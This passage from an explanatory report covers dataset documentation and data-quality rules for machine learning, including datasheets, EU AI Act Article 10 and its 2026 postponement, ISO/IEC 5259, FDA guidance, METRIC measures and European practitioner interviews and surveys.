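| Collector, as a code | Whether results depend on who took them | One nurse writes 120/80 for most patients |
| Instructions, with their version | Whether another person would give the same label | One tiny bleed counts as disease, or doesn't |
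| Exclusions, with numbers and reasons | Which cases are missing | A technician discards blurred photographs |
| Changes, with dates and old values | Whether a correction was right, and how to undo it | Someone recodes patients' ages |

The practitioners whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed in 2020 said that details of equipment, origin, weather, time and collection process were critical for judging a dataset. One, who worked on criminal justice in India, had noticed that the data varied with the season. But most records lacked some information, and the team had to reject data that might have been relevant.

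An American clean-energy team had no metadata (data about the data) for a power plant's readings, so it guessed the timestamps, which turned out not to match those in the satellite data. With a one-hour mismatch, every pair of readings is wrong even if each reading is accurate, and a model learns to connect the clouds at 10 o'clock with the electricity produced at 11.

Changes to data also need to be documented, even when there is a good reason for them. In a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, the creators recorded the age of every patient over 99 as 300 to protect their privacy. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) calculated an age range of 298 years for this dataset in *Metric Hub*. They knew the reason, but a developer who didn't might treat 300 as a real age when training a model.

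Good records also make faulty data quicker to correct. Suppose a clinic discovers that one of its cameras had a scratched lens from March to May. If each photograph has a date and a camera number, a doctor may have to review only 300 of 10,000 photographs, which takes 10 hours at two minutes each. Without those details, the doctor has to review all 10,000, which takes 333 hours.

### A lost dataset and a lunch break

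One American team in the 2020 interviews lost four months of medical robotics data because metadata were missing and collaborators had changed the schema, the definition of the dataset's fields, without understanding the context. Changes like this need to be recorded when they are made, since even a careful description written at the start would not cover them. If someone switches a column from millimeters to inches halfway through a project, later users need to know the date of the switch.

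The other team worked on aquaculture and had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean environment. It wrote a plan for the data in advance and took plenty of field notes. When the team later investigated a problem in the data, it was able to save a large part of the dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break. Sambasivan and colleagues don't describe the problem, but perhaps the readings looked wrong while nobody was attending to the equipment, and the team could remove those readings and keep the rest.

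These stories are weak evidence that notes save datasets in general. The ocean team knew it might never get another chance and was probably careful in other ways. People also remember the one note that mattered more readily than the hundreds that didn't.

Notes that take 15 minutes a day add up to 20 hours over four months (about 80 working days), while one person's work over the same period is 640 hours. The notes are therefore worth writing if they have more than about a 3 percent chance of saving that work, and an even smaller chance is enough when nobody can collect the data again.

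### Datasheets and the dataset lifecycle

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet's questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labeling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet for the city clinic's photographs should mention the discarded blurred pictures under cleaning, and should list screening in villages as an unsuitable use.

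A team can write a datasheet after finishing the dataset, when it may have forgotten its reasons or be tempted to improve them. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, criticize such after-the-fact justifications. They propose five documents, each modeled on one from software development:

- *Requirements specification:* who needs the data, for what, and which properties the data should have. For the eye project, this would include photographs from village health posts.
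- *Design document:* whether an existing dataset would do, how to meet the requirements, and what the team is assuming.
- *Implementation diary:* how the team carried out the design, why it did so in that way, and what went wrong. The lunch break would go here.
- *Testing report:* whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use.
- *Maintenance plan:* how the team will find and fix errors and data that have gone out of date.

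The order matters because teams write the requirements before they have data to defend. If the specification calls for village photographs and the dataset has none, the tester can see that the dataset fails. Hutchinson and colleagues also expect teams to revise earlier documents as they learn more, and assign people to each document, including a "data contester" for the maintenance plan. Such a role could have helped the Indian patrollers who disputed a poaching model's predictions.

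Their case rests on an analogy with software engineering, which can't show whether machine learning teams would maintain five documents. In a 2021 experiment on datasheets, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who were given a datasheet all opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This was one small test with a datasheet prepared for the purpose, and it didn't measure whether the engineers built better models.

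Documentation is much patchier in ordinary use. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of those that nobody had downloaded. Good descriptions may attract users, or popular datasets may have owners with more time. Even for popular datasets, only about 2 percent of the text covered considerations for using the data, which is the part a developer in another country would need most.

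### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this documentation a legal duty. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover those it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and medicine. Article 10 sets out what the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must do about data. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, since the article doesn't use this report's terms:

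| Clause | Requirement | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems trained on data must use training, validation and testing datasets that meet the criteria below | Scope |
| 2(a) | Manage the relevant design choices | Validity, fidelity |
| 2(b) | Manage collection and the origin of data, including the original purpose of personal data | Provenance |
| 2(c) | Manage annotation, labeling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation | Reliability, fidelity |
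| 2(d) | State assumptions about what the data should measure and represent | Validity, fidelity |
| 2(e) | Assess whether suitable data are available in sufficient quantity | Coverage |
| 2(f) | Examine possible biases that could harm health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Fidelity, validity |
| 2(g) | Detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Fidelity, validity |
| 2(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | Coverage |
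| 3 | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, with appropriate statistical properties | Fidelity, some reliability |
| 4 | Take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of use | Fidelity |
| 5 | Deleted in 2026; its content moved to Article 4a | None |
| 6 | For systems not trained on data, the criteria apply only to testing datasets | Scope |

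Clause 2(d) could have exposed the problem with the American hospital algorithm, had such a law applied to it, because its maker would have had to write down the assumption that patients' costs measure their need for care. Clause 2(f) places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a model that predicts poaching and sends rangers to places where they then find more snares. Clause 4 clearly applies to a model trained on sharp photographs and sold to clinics without a dark room. Under clause 3, a combination of datasets can meet the standard, so a provider could add village photographs to the city ones.

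The article covers reliability much less than fidelity. Clause 2(c) covers annotation, but the article does not expressly require a second annotator, a measure of agreement or repeated data collection. Labels can be judged "free of errors" only if there is a right answer to compare them with. If two doctors disagree about a borderline eye case, the article gives no rule for deciding whether the label is an error.

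Article 10 contains no numerical threshold, so a provider must decide what "sufficiently representative" means and defend the decision if an authority asks. It requires datasets to be "free of errors" only "to the best extent possible", a qualification missing from the summary on the European Commission's official web page *Article 10*, which also contains the current text. For systems that involve no training, clause 6 limits the rules to testing datasets, but the summary implies that they cover all datasets. The Commission notes that its summaries aren't legally binding.

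Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows the current text of the duties on records and tests. Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV, which lists the contents, mentions datasheets describing the origin, selection, labeling and cleaning of training data. Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Article 13, instructions for users must include the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups and specifications for input data. An eye-screening company could use the input specifications to state how sharp a photograph must be.

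Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", but it lets them choose the numbers, provided they do so beforehand. A company might decide, for example, that the model must find at least 90 percent of diseased eyes. If the test data are unreliable, passing the test doesn't show that the model meets that threshold.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients because the hospital had recorded race. Article 4a lets providers use such data only in exceptional cases, when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects patients but may prevent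 a later auditor from repeating the calculation, so the provider should keep the code, the group totals and the results.

### When the European rules apply

As of December 2026, the duties in Article 10 don't yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under product-safety laws, such as many medical devices. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It entered into force on July 27, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

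Explanations written before July 2026 can therefore give outdated clause numbers as well as outdated dates. For example, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by James Davenport, still refers to paragraphs 2 to 5 of Article 10. Davenport leads a working group on the European committee that is preparing standards for the Act.

The amendment also states that if a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An eye-screening product launched in July 2028 could stay on the market with training data that nobody has examined under Article 10. An unchanged design is weak evidence of safety, because drift can make a model perform worse even if the model stays the same.

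Article 10 doesn't apply to car safety systems, which come under separate vehicle laws that the EU intends to update with corresponding requirements. For medical devices, the amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases, so device makers can't yet be sure how much of Article 10 they will have to follow.

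### Standards and medical guidance

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard for the AI Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Following an ordinary international standard gives no such legal protection, though it may help a company organize its work.

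ISO/IEC 5259 is the main international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its first five parts came out in 2024 and 2025. Part 2 defines characteristics such as accuracy, balance and representativeness, and how to measure them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 describes the steps of the process, including labeling, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organization's leaders. A company that adopts the series chooses its own targets, so one company could accept 1 percent wrong labels and another 10 percent, and both could conform.

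In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators advise developers to use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test sets independent, and base reference labels on the best available methods. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes the EU, adopted a revised version in January 2025.

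In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks companies to describe how they collected, cleaned and labeled their data, and how well the data represent the intended patients. A reviewer can then ask about gaps, such as why the data include no photographs from a certain camera. These are recommendations, so a company may justify another approach. The draft sets no general minimum standard for data quality, which makes sense because the consequences of a label error can range from none to death, depending on the device.

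In Europe, the medical device regulation requires clinical evidence that a product is safe and works as intended. A 2025 guide from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board explains how that regulation and the AI Act apply together, but it predates the new deadlines. A manufacturer can prepare a single technical file that covers both sets of rules. For medicines, European regulators have had a separate data quality framework since 2023. It uses "reliability" to mean how closely data reflect what they are meant to measure, which is closer to what this report calls fidelity. A company's "reliability" section may therefore contain no repeated measurements.

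| Document | Names properties | Requires a process | Sets a threshold for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes | Yes, once it applies | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Yes | Yes, for organizations that adopt it | No; each chooses its own |
| 2021 principles for medical devices | Yes | Recommends practices | No |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Yes | Recommends what to report | No general one |
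| European data framework for medicines | Yes | Recommends assessment | No general one |
| METRIC | Yes, 26 | No | No |
| Metric Hub | Gives measures for 14 of the 26 | Recommends a way to choose them | No |

### METRIC and its library of measures

METRIC, in the last two rows, is a framework for judging whether data suit a particular medical use of machine learning. Its 26 properties belong to five groups: the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Originally, it listed what to examine but not how to calculate the answers. Becker and colleagues have now collected 60 measures for the 14 properties that teams can assess mostly with numbers. Each measure has a card that explains its formula, uses and pitfalls. Teams can choose among the measures by answering a series of questions, such as whether a correct answer exists to compare with.

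Becker and colleagues tried 16 of the measures on the heart recordings. One of them, the Hill number, shows how many equally common groups would give the same variety as the data:

Hill number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each group).

If half the patients are men and half are women, the Hill number for sex is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. Becker and colleagues made a subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, for which it is 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. They also made a subset with recordings from a single type of device, which reduced the Hill number for devices from 5.59 to 1.00.

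The measure therefore reflects a known imbalance, but it can't show how much imbalance is acceptable. A value of 1.47 might be right for a disease that mostly affects men, while a perfect 2.00 would not make the dataset representative if all the women in it were young and healthy. Judging fidelity requires comparing the dataset with the patients the system will serve, and the Hill number is calculated from the dataset alone.

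The trial was also limited by a lack of repeated data. Most of the heart recordings had labels from only one annotator, so Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate a measure of label noise. They also had no trusted measurement to compare the recordings with, so for accuracy they used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is. Low entropy may mean that a recording is clean, but it isn't good evidence of accuracy, because a badly calibrated device can produce smooth, predictable readings that are all wrong.

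Average entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.13 in the subset from one type of device, but the patients' ages and diagnoses changed too, so it is hard to tell whether the equipment had an effect. Becker and colleagues accept that they have no thresholds and doubt that one fixed set could suit every use. They suggest studying how much each kind of fault harms a model. A team could start by adding known errors to its own data and finding the point at which the model misses too many patients.

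### Fourteen practitioners in Europe

Many companies would currently struggle to supply the records these rules require. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, transportation and health, and four were legal and compliance staff in auditing. The interviews included imagined cases, such as a useful dataset of unclear origin, so that participants could discuss problems without accusing their own employers.

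Responsibility was often split. One participant's team assumed the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal department thought the team was controlling them. Engineers who brought in data didn't always know what mattered for the model, and those who built the model didn't know who had checked the data. A data scientist at a bank would have had to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to reconstruct one dataset's full history.

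Teams usually wrote documents such as datasheets after the work, and the documents soon went out of date. Versions in code, notebooks and internal websites contradicted each other, which people tended to notice during an audit. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only when something had gone wrong. The engineer said the team could show an auditor what it had tested last month but not what had happened at every step.

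The bank's data scientist spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. Teams also had to work out afterwards why a model used certain fields, because their software recorded what had changed but not the reason. The data scientist called this "detective work we shouldn't have to do". Wang and Groth give no figure for how long this took.

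Missing records also make it harder to respect people's rights. If a customer asks a company to delete their data, an engineer can remove the original row but may not know which training sets and calculated values still include it. One participant said they might try a dataset of unclear origin "just to see if it helps", despite knowing this would not meet legal standards. Others said they would block such a dataset until someone clarified how it was collected.

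Wang and Groth recruited a small sample through professional networks and events. Most of the technical participants worked for very large companies, which can afford more compliance staff than a startup. The interviews took place before Article 10 applied, when participants knew much more about the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, than about the AI Act. The interviews are good evidence of how documentation fails, but not of how many companies have these problems.

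### The European survey

A companion survey by Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, gives some numbers. The researchers began recruiting in November 2024 through contacts at more than 50 organizations and online communities. Of the 250 people who started, 185 from 24 EU countries gave complete answers. They could choose several problems from a list:

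| Problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Missing critical values | 80 (43%) |
| Lack of documentation | 76 (41%) |
| Data privacy issues | 68 (37%) |
| Incorrect values | 61 (33%) |
| Data bias | 56 (30%) |

The 95 percent interval for the share of respondents who reported a lack of documentation is 34 to 48 percent, but this accounts only for random variation. Respondents passed the survey on to colleagues, so several could have been describing the same badly documented project. The survey result also isn't comparable with the share of practitioners in the 2020 interviews who reported harm from poor documentation, because the survey asked about problems but not their consequences.

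When asked why they dealt with data problems, 68 percent of respondents mentioned the effect on model performance, the most common reason. A team motivated by model performance may overlook faults that don't lower a test score.

Respondents who worked with legal teams knew an average of 3.8 of the survey's regulatory topics, compared with 1.9 among those who didn't. They also felt responsible for more of the topics. Wang and colleagues reasonably see this as support for closer cooperation with legal teams, but the difference could have other causes. For example, people in hospitals and public agencies have more rules to learn and are also more likely to have access to lawyers. The survey didn't test whether cooperation led to better data.

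Even specialists can oversimplify the law. A table in the survey paper lists "error-free" datasets as an obligation under Article 10, although the paper's text elsewhere includes the words "to the best extent possible". An engineer who relied on the table might think compliance is impossible.

### Paperwork or traceable faults

Critics of such rules worry that companies will produce documents instead of better data. The interviews give this objection some support. Teams that spend weeks translating technical work into a 200-page report have less time to check labels. A compliance participant described teams that felt "free to do whatever we want" after the legal department had approved the initial design. The EU acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, though it blamed late standards and national arrangements rather than documentation as such. It has also promised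 smaller companies a simplified form.

Documentation can also be false. A nurse who invents a urine result can also invent the time of the test, and a company can describe a dataset as representative without visiting any of the places it is supposed to represent.

The reply is that people can trace and repair faults only if they have records. The lunch-break note, the ImageNet snake and the robotics team's loss all support this, and Boyd's experiment suggests that documentation can also help newcomers notice problems. But three stories and one small experiment can't show how often records prevent harm. Nobody can yet compare high-risk systems before and after Article 10, because its duties haven't started. The studies described here also don't compare the number of data faults in similar teams with and without good records.

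The two positions partly concern different kinds of document. Most of the evidence of waste concerns reports people write later for auditors, while the best examples of useful records are short notes made at the time. Wang and colleagues recommend software that captures evidence as data pass through it, which would reduce the writing and the guesswork. It could record the camera number and every change to a file, but a person would still have to explain why the technician threw photographs away.

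Regulators could also test the records directly. An auditor might pick 20 training examples at random and ask the company to trace each one to its instrument, place, collector and labeling instructions. If the company can trace only 12, the share of traceable examples in the whole dataset is probably between 36 and 81 percent. Even at the top of that range, about a fifth of the examples would be untraceable, which is a serious gap in the records.
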